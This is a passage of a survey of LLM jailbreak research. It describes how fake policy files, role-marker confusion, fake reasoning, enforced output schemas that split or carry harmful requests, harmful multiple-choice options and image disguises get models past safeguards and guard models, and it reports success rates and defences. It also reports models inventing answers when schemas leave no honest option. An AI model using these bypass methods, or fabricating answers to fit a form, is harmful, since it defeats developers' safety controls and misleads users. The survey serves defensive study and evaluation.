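A model's resistance to one attack of this kind is weak evidence that it will resist another. CodeAttack, an older method that hides the request inside code, succeeded no more than 9% of the time against gpt-oss-20B in the same set-up, while BreakFun used a different task and got a different result. BreakFun's 89% success rate also shouldn't be assumed to apply to XML or JSON wrapping, because the attack depends on simulating a program and uses neither format.

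### Fixed disguises against 2026 models

No one appears to have published a test of XML or JSON wrapping by itself on the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It applied six fixed disguises to 7,826 harmful requests. The disguises included encodings, ciphers, role-play and splitting the request into pieces. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models voted that it was.

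These disguises worked in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if each success involved a different request, they would have worked for about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. An attack that used the model's replies to search for better wordings succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5.

Splitting a request into pieces resembles the toy JSON example with "pan" and "cake" in separate fields, so a simple wrapper like that would probably do poorly against these two models. The evidence that SQL or simulated programs would also do poorly is weaker, because the study included nothing like them. It also covered only one company's models. A low success rate for fixed disguises doesn't make format irrelevant, because a search that rewrites its prompts could in principle try new formats too.

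Newer models aren't always safer. Franco didn't test the fixed disguises on Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, but a single persuasive rewording got past it on 7.6% of requests, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Some of these rewordings appealed to authority in prose, as a fake settings file does through its format.

### The instruction hierarchy

An assistant often receives conflicting instructions from different sources, so model developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks those sources. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Developer messages come from whoever builds an application on the model. If a bakery's developer message limits an assistant to bread, and a customer asks it for pancakes, the assistant should stick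 to bread.

Systems that use tools need a longer ranking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives this one, in which the sign ≻ means "outranks":

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

"History" means the earlier conversation, and "tool" means material the model has fetched, such as an email or a web page. According to the paper, whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside an organisation. The same retrieved email may be plain information in one context and imply a request to share those details in another, in which case the model should follow the system prompt. A filter can't distinguish the two cases by the email's format, because the format is the same in both.

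The application adds the chat template markers that separate these sources, and a user normally can't insert them. A fake settings file therefore arrives inside the user's markers, however official its own tags look. A conventional program with access controls would give the file only the user's permissions. A language model has no such controls built in and relies on training to give some sources more weight, which works unevenly. *Position, Role or Label?* cites an earlier test of eight models that found three groups: some followed the hierarchy, some were unaffected by it, and some tended to do the opposite.

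### Policy Puppetry

In April 2025, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer reported in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* that prompts resembling a policy file could override both a developer's instructions and a model's safety training. They called the method Policy Puppetry. They said a single template worked against all the major models, and that this was the first bypass to do so since developers began training models on the instruction hierarchy.

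The evidence is a table that lists the attack as effective against 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and several versions of Llama. The attack needed "minor adjustments" for o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5. The table gives no success rates, and the researchers don't state in the post how many requests they tried on each model or how they judged the answers, so a "yes" could mean that the attack nearly always worked or that it worked once.

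HiddenLayer also sells a product for detecting such attacks and recommends it in the post. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want numbers to support it. The claim still spread widely. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated it in the headline and attributed it to HiddenLayer in the text.

The universal template combined the policy format with two older jailbreak methods: role-play and, for some requests and models, spelling that replaces letters with digits. McCauley and colleagues didn't test the template with each method removed in turn, and they noted that the prompt didn't have to be strictly XML. So the results can't show that the policy format caused the bypass.

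A simpler demonstration in the same post comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. The researchers set up a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt required a fixed refusal to any request for medical advice. A user message written like a configuration file got it to provide a treatment plan, with no fictional scene or altered spelling. But the message also ruled out apologies and refusals as replies, which brings in competing objectives, so the result can't be attributed to the format alone. It is also only one example, and it tested a rule set by a developer, which may be easier to override than safety training.

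There is little independent evidence. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) used HiddenLayer's published template as a baseline for comparison with their own attacks, in tests centred on gpt-oss. They did not set out to check the claim about all major models or to find out whether the policy format matters. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones on HiddenLayer's list, and the post has no results for them.

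### How a model can mistake who is speaking

Later research supports the idea behind Policy Puppetry better than HiddenLayer's own evidence does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent the source of a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, then trained probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

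The researchers then gave four open models text from real users inside the markers for tool output. The text's style affected the probes' classifications more than the markers did. Depending on the model, the probes gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool text.

Plain statements about a command's source also had an effect. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages using 212 different surrounding texts, 24% of which declared that the command came from the user. When the texts were ranked by how strongly the model represented the command as user text, these declarations made up all of the top 5%. Over 1,000 attempts, the model obeyed 2% of the time in the group where this representation was weakest and 70% in the group where it was strongest. These were prompt injections, but the weakness would matter just as much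 when a user does the impersonating.

The researchers also tested jailbreaks by adding fake reasoning to a user's message, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. Under ordinary conditions, six OpenAI models gave harmful answers to no more than 4% of the requests. With the fake reasoning, the rate was between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for gpt-oss and o4-mini. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. Most of the effect came from the style. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

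A fake policy file could plausibly work the same way, by looking like configuration that carries the operator's authority, but these experiments imitated only users and model reasoning. In their work on system messages, Ye and colleagues found that text registered as less system-like the later it appeared, and that inserting genuine system markers made no difference. A fake settings file might therefore owe some of its influence to where it appears in the conversation. *Position, Role or Label?* notes that the earlier studies it reviews never compared the same instruction in its real role and as a labelled line while keeping the order of messages fixed, so they can't separate the effect of an official-looking label from the effect of position.

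## Output schemas that limit how a model can answer

Once a caller attaches an output schema, software outside the model blocks any answer that doesn't fit it, which can include every ordinary refusal. A fake settings file, by contrast, works only if the model treats it as genuine.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the answer. For example, a program called Outlines compiles a JSON schema into a finite state machine (*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, 2026). The machine tracks the current position in the document and blocks tokens that would make the document invalid.

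The system then repeats a short loop for each token of the answer. In the version that Geng and colleagues set out, it works roughly like this:

1. The software uses the text written so far to find its place in the grammar.
2. It marks every token that could still lead to a valid document.
3. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of each unmarked token to zero.
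5. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, then picks the next token from them.

The last two steps amount to one formula. If P(v) is the model's own probability for token v, the new probability is

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u) if the grammar allows v, and 0 if it doesn't

where the sum runs over all the allowed tokens u. This rescaling is called renormalisation.

Suppose a user asks the assistant with the pancake ban which topping goes best on a pancake, and attaches a schema that permits only "syrup", "lemon" or "jam". For simplicity, we treat each possible answer as a single token.

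| Answer | Model's own probability | Allowed by the schema? | Probability after renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| Syrup | 0.06 | Yes | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Lemon | 0.03 | Yes | 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Jam | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 |

The assistant refuses nine times out of ten without the schema but always names a topping with it, although the model is the same. Raising the probability of refusal to 0.999 wouldn't change the result with the schema if the toppings shared the remaining 0.001 in the same proportions. Training that only makes a refusal more likely therefore can't help here, though training could still change which of the permitted answers the model gives.

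A model can write a refusal in a field that accepts free text, but if the field only accepts values from a closed list, it can refuse only if the list includes a refusal. The model also can't stop early, because the grammar blocks the token that ends the answer until the document is complete.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A user can also ask for JSON in the prompt without enforcing a schema. The request may create competing objectives that push the model to comply, but every token remains available, so the model can still refuse in a sentence, which it can't do when the schema is enforced.

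OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, distinguishes an older "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON, from an enforced schema, which also guarantees the right fields and values. OpenAI has supported enforced schemas since GPT-4o, and Google supports them for Gemini. Developers who run open models themselves can enforce schemas with common serving software such as vLLM and SGLang.

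Anthropic and xAI now appear to offer enforcement too. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast through the companies' own structured output services, which could enforce JSON but not the other formats in the study.

Lee and colleagues studied why models often reason less accurately when they have to answer in a set format. On six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it accounted for a drop of 1.6 points. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request alone. The study measured accuracy rather than safety, but it shows that comparing free text with an enforced schema can mislead, because some of the difference may come from asking for the format rather than enforcing it.

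OpenAI's system also gives the model a way to refuse, which simple constrained decoding lacks. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, refusals of unsafe requests appear in a separate part of the response. The current guide warns developers that a refusal may not match their schema. OpenAI hasn't published how this works internally, so outsiders can only test how often the model refuses this way.

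### Requests carried by the schema

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the main tests of schemas as a jailbreak channel in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, which the ACM's CCS security conference will publish in November 2026.

The simpler attack put the harmful text openly in the schema and kept the prompt harmless. The software enforced the schema, so the model had to write that text as part of its answer, and it then tended to continue from there. Across five collections of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on average against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with about 21% when the same requests were typed plainly.

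A guard that receives only the prompt misses this attack. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the schema to Llama Guard 3, a text guard from Meta, the attack's average success rate fell to 7.9%, lower than the rate for simply typing the question.

Their other attack split the request between the prompt and the schema, much as the toy JSON example put "pan" in one field and "cake" in another. Neither part looked harmful alone, and the model combined them. Without a guard, the attack succeeded between 94.3% and 99.5% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, four flagship models of 2025. When the schema was audited, it still succeeded between 92.7% and 97.8% of the time.

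The researchers then used GPT-4o as a guard for GPT-4o, having it read the prompt and the schema together. The split attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% without a guard. The table shows how many attacks different guards detected on AdvBench, one of the five collections.

| Attack and what the guard reads | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation service | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
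| Request openly in the schema; guard reads the schema | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Request split; guard reads the schema | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Request split; guard reads prompt and schema | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Request split across two turns; guard reads one turn at a time | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The guard needs both halves, since detection falls almost to nothing without them, and it also has to put them together as the protected model does. The last row suggests that it needs earlier turns of the conversation too. Zhang and colleagues argue that rereading long conversations at every turn would take too many resources, although they didn't measure this.

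The 75.8% figure is uncertain because the paper reports the GPT-4o guard's detection rate as 24.2% in one place and 18.5% in another, and only the first matches a success rate of 75.8%. Llama Guard detected slightly more of the split attacks, which would imply a success rate of about 71%. Most attacks got past both guards, but these were general models from 2024, and a newer guard trained on split requests might do much better.

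The split attack also depends on whether the model can reassemble the request. Its success rate averaged 86.4% on GPT-4o mini, and the researchers attribute the lower rate to failed reconstruction rather than refusals. On Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, it succeeded 24% of the time, while the simpler attack reached 84%.

### What JSON does to the chance of a refusal

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the probability of refusal in one open model, Phi-3.5-MoE, changed as they added parts of the attack. For a plain harmful request, it was close to 100%. Putting the answer in JSON format roughly halved it, even before the schema contained anything harmful. This fits the evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply.

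When the schema also contained the harmful request, direct refusals disappeared, but the model still gave a high probability to harmless continuations. A model that can't refuse may still give a vague or safe answer. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after further additions to the attack.

This was a case study of one model from 2024, so "roughly half" is not a general estimate. It also didn't separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it.

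### Circuit breakers under a schema

Circuit breakers are a training method that aims to stop harmful answers partway through. When the trained model's internal state starts to resemble one that leads to harmful text, the model redirects that state and the answer breaks down. This should work better against schema attacks than ordinary refusal training, because it doesn't rely on the answer's opening words. But if the software has blocked the token that ends the answer, the model has to keep writing and can at best produce useless text.

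Zhang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests to compare the ordinary Llama 3 8B with a version trained this way. They also tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method for writing text jailbreaks.

| Attack success rate | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreak alone | 82% | 6% |
| Harmful request openly in the schema | 84% | 32% |
| Request split between prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
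| Text jailbreak and open schema together | 94% | 78% |

Circuit breakers greatly reduced the success of the two attacks that had worked well, but combining the text jailbreak with the schema still succeeded on 39 of the 50 requests. The researchers suggest that the jailbreak's framing kept the model from entering the state that triggers the circuit breaker, while the schema made the model continue its answer. They didn't measure the model's internal states to confirm this.

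The training had little visible effect on the model's ability to follow harmless schemas. Across four levels of difficulty, the two models produced valid output at similar rates, and the protected model did slightly better on the hardest level. Those rates measure only whether the output fitted the schema, not the quality of the content.

### Disclosure, replication and limits

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google in early 2025. They also told the maintainers of XGrammar, open-source software that enforces schemas, who acknowledged the vulnerability. The paper records no reply from the two companies, and the researchers say they can't see what internal defences the companies have added. The split attack worked on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so any fix OpenAI had made by then didn't stop it.

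The ACM gave the paper a "Results Reproduced" badge, meaning other people obtained its main results using the researchers' own materials. This is a useful check on the code, but not an independent test with new requests and newer models.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) shows more directly than the hidden requests do that removing the option to refuse can be enough. The researchers typed harmful coding requests openly and required the answer to follow the standard grammar of a programming language, which rules out a refusal in prose. Across ten models and four collections of requests, the attack success rate rose by more than 30 percentage points on average, and by more than 40 on the commercial models, which included GPT-5. These rates include some weak answers, because the researchers counted code that carried out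 only part of a harmful request as a success. The experiment covers code rather than JSON.

The main study has several limitations. GPT-4o judged whether the attacks succeeded, and in one experiment it was also the target and the guard. The guards checked the model's inputs, so the results don't show what an output classifier would have caught. All the commercial models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers left out preview versions such as Gemini 3 Pro. They also excluded Anthropic's models because the company's public service didn't then let users enforce a JSON schema. Lee and colleagues have since used a service that allows this with Claude, so that reason no longer holds, but their study included no attacks.

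### Multiple-choice questions with no safe answer

A developer can accidentally leave a model with no way to refuse. A schema for sorting customer messages into four categories may have no "none of these" option, and a quiz tool may require one of four letters whatever the question.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested how models respond when every choice is harmful. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and gave each question four harmful options and no option to decline. They put the questions to 14 models in seven formats, starting with an open question and adding pressure to choose. No software enforced the choice, so a model could always write a refusal instead.

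Many models that refused the open question complied with the multiple-choice version. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 31.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.0% to 72.3%, when the prompt asked the model to choose an option and explain why. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from near zero to only 1.7% and 5.7%.

The main measure includes answers that merely choose or justify the least bad of four bad options, as long as they give more than its letter. Such answers may be harmless, so Chen and colleagues also counted only those that contained usable steps or information. On this stricter measure, the average over all the models rose from about 5% to just over 50% in both languages. It fell to 31.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in English when the prompt also asked openly for a procedure and a better method. Perhaps models recognise a harmful request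 more easily when someone asks for instructions.

Harmful options seem to matter more than the multiple-choice format. When the researchers kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones, four models gave seriously harmful answers at most 2.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% to 71.0% with the original options. Removing the options cut GPT-4o's rate from 31.0% to 8.7%. Harmful options supply part of the answer, so the model only has to elaborate on one.

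Resistance to these questions didn't carry over to questions written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5.7% to 99.7% on Chinese questions written by GPT-5. The 99.7% is hard to interpret because the generated questions may be milder or more ambiguous, and the researchers didn't apply their stricter measure to them.

The study assumes an attacker who rewrites a harmful request. The same conditions could arise without an attacker, for example if a moderation tool asks a model to rank harmful posts, but the study didn't test real applications.

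### Forms that demand an answer nobody has

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a July study by an independent researcher, tests whether a model will admit that it doesn't know something when the output schema has no place to say so. The study involves no attacker and no harmful request.

In the main test, a model received a social media post with the number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies. It then had to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description had to be invented. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in JSON with required fields that allowed neither. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models.

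| Share of answers that invented a reaction | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that required fields can cause a model to invent reactions, because it almost always answered honestly in prose and never did with required fields. Usman presents the effect as general because ten of the 13 models invented reactions every time with required fields. But most of those ten also did so nearly every time in prose, so the required fields can't explain much of their behaviour.

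Claude Haiku and Claude Opus mostly avoided inventing anything by ignoring the schema and explaining the problem in prose. They could do this because the schema was only a request in the prompt. An application that expects JSON would treat these honest replies as errors and fail.

Another test used five open models, with the schema enforced in the decoder. When the schema didn't allow the answer "insufficient evidence", the models invented answers 98% to 100% of the time. When it did, they still invented answers every time. In about 200 trials, they never chose "insufficient evidence" for the three fields that described the reaction, though they chose it 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was.

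The type of field mattered too. In another test, models had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call that no one had transcribed. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from a closed list, but in the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available.

An instruction may not fix the problem. Usman told six models not to infer how people felt and to report missing evidence. This made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5, when the output had required fields, although a similar instruction had worked well when the output was prose. The test used only ten trials per model.

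The study has one author and uses artificial examples, all in English and from two settings. It tested the commercial models through the companies' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Inventing a customer's mood is far less serious than helping with a crime. Still, the results show that a model can identify the right answer in prose but fail to give it when its output must follow a schema, even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

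### Letting the model refuse

The obvious remedy is to add a refusal value, such as "cannot answer" or "insufficient evidence", to every closed list. In the pancake example, adding "refuse" to the three toppings would restore the original probabilities if the model gave that value the same probability as an ordinary refusal, and whether it does depends on the model.

Chen and colleagues added a refusal as a fifth option in their English questions. The rates below are for the prompt in which they told the model to choose an option and explain.

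| Share of harmful answers | Four harmful options | With a refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The option nearly solved the problem for five of the six models. Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, chose it only 2.0% of the time. Usman found a similar split among newer models. GPT-5.5 used the option every time and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did, while all nine open models still invented answers at least 60% of the time. Developers who add a refusal value therefore need to test whether their model uses it.

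Training can help when a model ignores the option. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions with refusals and 210 harmless ones with normal answers. Its rate of harmful answers on 60 new questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and it still answered all the harmless test questions. An earlier attempt without the harmless examples had taught it to refuse multiple-choice questions in general.

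A refusal value in the schema helps when an honest developer writes the schema, but a jailbreaker can leave it out, so the provider has to supply a way to refuse. Zhang and colleagues propose refusal tokens that a user's grammar can't block, though they didn't build or test them. OpenAI's separate refusal channel serves the same purpose, but it was already available when Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Providing a way to refuse helps only if the model recognises the request as harmful and uses it.

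Zhang, Lu and Li trained models to write harmless, unrelated code whenever a grammar prevents them from refusing a harmful request. They rejected a fixed response, such as a comment saying that the model refuses, because an attacker could tighten the grammar to forbid it. Varied harmless code is harder to forbid without also forbidding the code the attacker wants. In their tests, the training lowered the success rate of harmful requests under attack to below the rate with no attack, and performance on ordinary programming tasks fell only slightly. The same idea might work for JSON fields that accept free text, but it can't help with a closed list in which every permitted value is harmful.

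## How attack success is measured and why published rates differ

Two recent tests of FigStep, which writes a request inside an image, gave very different results for Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.9% of the requests in a test by Azulay and colleagues, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 1% of those in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, by Chen and colleagues. Both figures are attack success rates, but the tests used different models, requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

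Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula for the rate when each request gets up to k attempts:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer in k attempts / all requests

The attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success, on the number of attempts allowed (k), and on the model's settings, such as how randomly it chooses words.

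### What a judge counts as success

Azulay and colleagues sort responses into four grades. A refusal declines the task. A misunderstanding is incoherent or off-topic, such as a description of the picture. Partial compliance attempts the task but omits important details, and full compliance gives clear, usable information.

StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, gives each reply a number from 0 to 1. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a judge model compare the reply with the original forbidden request. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. Each rating is rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and the score is

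score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. With made-up ratings, replies to a banned request for a pancake recipe might score as follows.

| Reply | Grade | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | any | any | 0 |
| A description of the paper the request is written on | Misunderstanding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
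| "Make a batter and fry it." | Partial compliance | 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| A full recipe with quantities and times | Full compliance | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a misunderstanding.

To get a success rate, researchers also have to pick a threshold. Chen and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as a success, while Nguyen and colleagues require more than 0.5. A reply rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it would count as a success only under Chen and colleagues' rule. A reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts as a success in both studies, but Azulay and colleagues might grade it as partial compliance and count it as a failure.

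Many older studies searched replies for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with five people's ratings of 1,361 replies from models of 2023 and 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than the people did, while the StrongREJECT judge scored them 0.01 higher. The phrase search also tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human raters.

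Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in October 2026. They tested eight text jailbreaks on three open models, two of them from 2023. When they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a phrase search counted 96.0% of attempts as successful, but a model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

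A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%. It gave 0% to an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, while the StrongREJECT judge gave the same attack 37.3%. So neither judge was consistently stricter, and no fixed correction could convert one judge's rates into the other's.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) suggests that the instructions given to a judge matter as well as the model behind it. It compared six scoring methods, and their agreement with human labels differed substantially although most used the same judge model. StrongREJECT was among the best, as was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller criteria and scores each one.

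### Best-of-k arithmetic

An attacker who can retry has more chances to succeed. If every attempt on every request had the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts were independent, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher, which writes a request in symbols and supplies a key, succeeded on 15.1% of requests in a single attempt against Claude Haiku 4.5. If attempts were independent and every request were equally likely to succeed, five attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.849⁵ = 55.9% of requests. The observed rate was 40.9%, and the rates for the other models were also lower than this formula predicts.

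| Visual cipher | One attempt | Five attempts, by the formula | Five attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1% | 55.9% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | 34.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.3% | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.9% | 99.3% | 86.2% |

The most likely reason is that requests differ in difficulty. If Claude never answered half of them and answered the other half 30% of the time, a single attempt would succeed on 15% of requests and five attempts would succeed on 0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 41.6%, close to what the researchers observed. Other mixtures would fit too. Chance may explain part of Claude's gap, since 15.1% is only 24 of 159 requests, but it is unlikely to explain a shortfall in all six models.

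Retrying therefore helps an attacker a lot with some requests and hardly at all with others, so a reader can't use the formula to convert a published single-attempt rate into a best-of-five rate, or the reverse.

Even a plain request can succeed if someone repeats it often enough. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and it answered none of them on a single attempt. When they sent each request 100 times, the StrongREJECT judge rated at least one response a success for half of the requests.

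Some of those successes may be judging errors, which also accumulate over repeated attempts. If an attack never worked, but a judge checked 100 answers to each request and wrongly marked 1% of them as successes, it would report at least one success on 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming its errors were independent.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against Vicuna, another 2023 model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the nested-fiction attack by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both attacks to five candidate answers per request, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. They also reduced the number of separate searches it could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

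### Five image attacks on five models

Chen and colleagues' tests give the clearest recent comparison of image attacks because they used the same 313 requests and the same judge for every attack and model. The requests came from StrongREJECT's collection, and the judge was GPT-4o mini using StrongREJECT's instructions. Each model got one attempt per request.

Besides FigStep, the researchers tested mirrored writing and Base64, two disguises from Multi-Modal Linkage. They also tested VisCo, which supplies a misleading context with a matching image, and CS-DJ, which splits a request into three pieces of text and shows them in a grid with nine distracting pictures. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025.

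| Attack success rate | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| Mirrored writing | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Base64 writing | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

No single success rate describes any of these attacks. FigStep succeeded between 0% and 73% of the time, and mirrored writing between 2% and 96%. A model's resistance to one attack was also a poor predictor of its resistance to another. GPT-4o refused FigStep completely but was highly vulnerable to mirrored writing, while Claude resisted every attack except CS-DJ.

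In earlier studies, FigStep succeeded against GPT-4o on 2% to 48% of requests. The later drop to zero may partly reflect the choice of requests, because Souly and colleagues kept only those that the leading models of the time refused. The threshold did not affect the result, because none of GPT-4o's replies to FigStep scored above 0.011.

In 2024, Multi-Modal Linkage succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 22.4% and 69.4% of the time. The two disguises that Chen and colleagues retested almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they remained effective against GPT-4o and the small open models, so some models released in 2025 still had the weakness.

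### What the image contributes

To check whether the image matters, Chen and colleagues also sent the 313 requests to GPT-4o as plain text and with an unrelated photograph. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the plain-text requests, 0.0% of those with the photograph and 28.4% of those with the CS-DJ images, so attaching just any picture isn't enough.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the image. The attack moves the request into the picture and types a harmless instruction in its place, so the wording changes too. The comparison also lacked a text-only version of the same disguise, like the ones Azulay and colleagues used for their ciphers and riddles.

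The researchers then varied one feature of the images at a time while keeping the typed words identical. Only the relevance of the distracting pictures to the request held up as a separate cause. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing scenes generated for a request with those generated for a different one lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. The number of pictures, their source, their file size and a measure of their visual detail stayed the same.

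For example, a split-up request for a pancake recipe would work better surrounded by pictures of breakfast than by pictures of gardening. Swapping scenes lowered the attack success rate by 8.9 points even when the swaps were only between requests in the same category of harm.

The effect wasn't statistically significant on the other four models. On a second set of 119 requests, the rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 6 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose their rule for attributing causes after collecting the data, and they say the result needs a fresh test.

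Another experiment, on Gemma, first gave a misleading result because the smaller picture grids left out the text of the request. The success rate rose from 2.9% to 45.7% as the researchers enlarged the grid from one picture to twelve, which made visual clutter seem to weaken the model's safety. When they kept the text in place and varied only the number of different distracting pictures, the rate stayed at about 46%.

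### How far to trust the judge

Chen and colleagues had one person check 250 of the judge's decisions. The person and the judge agreed on 80.0% of them. Some agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.594, the judge was useful but far from interchangeable with a person. That value implies that the two would agree about 51% of the time by chance.

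The sample was chosen to include many borderline replies, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher. But it covered only FigStep and three variations of it, so it doesn't measure how well the judge handled mirrored writing or CS-DJ. Only one person annotated it, so it also doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

A second automatic judge differed from the first by as much as 18 percentage points on the same condition. The first judge found no successes in GPT-4o's replies to FigStep and the variations, while the second found between 4.8% and 9.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore put little weight on the exact size of differences around 10 points. By that standard, FigStep's 73% on GLM and 0% on GPT-4o are clearly different, but CS-DJ's 32% on Claude and 28% on GPT-4o are not.

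Azulay and colleagues use a majority vote of three judges, which reduces the influence of any one judge's errors. The judges' most common dispute, in 221 of 3,975 evaluations, was whether a reply was a misunderstanding or full compliance, which determines whether the attack counts as a success. Including disputes over whether a reply was full compliance or either partial compliance or refusal, the judges disagreed about full compliance in 332 evaluations (8.4%).

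### Why the FigStep retests disagree

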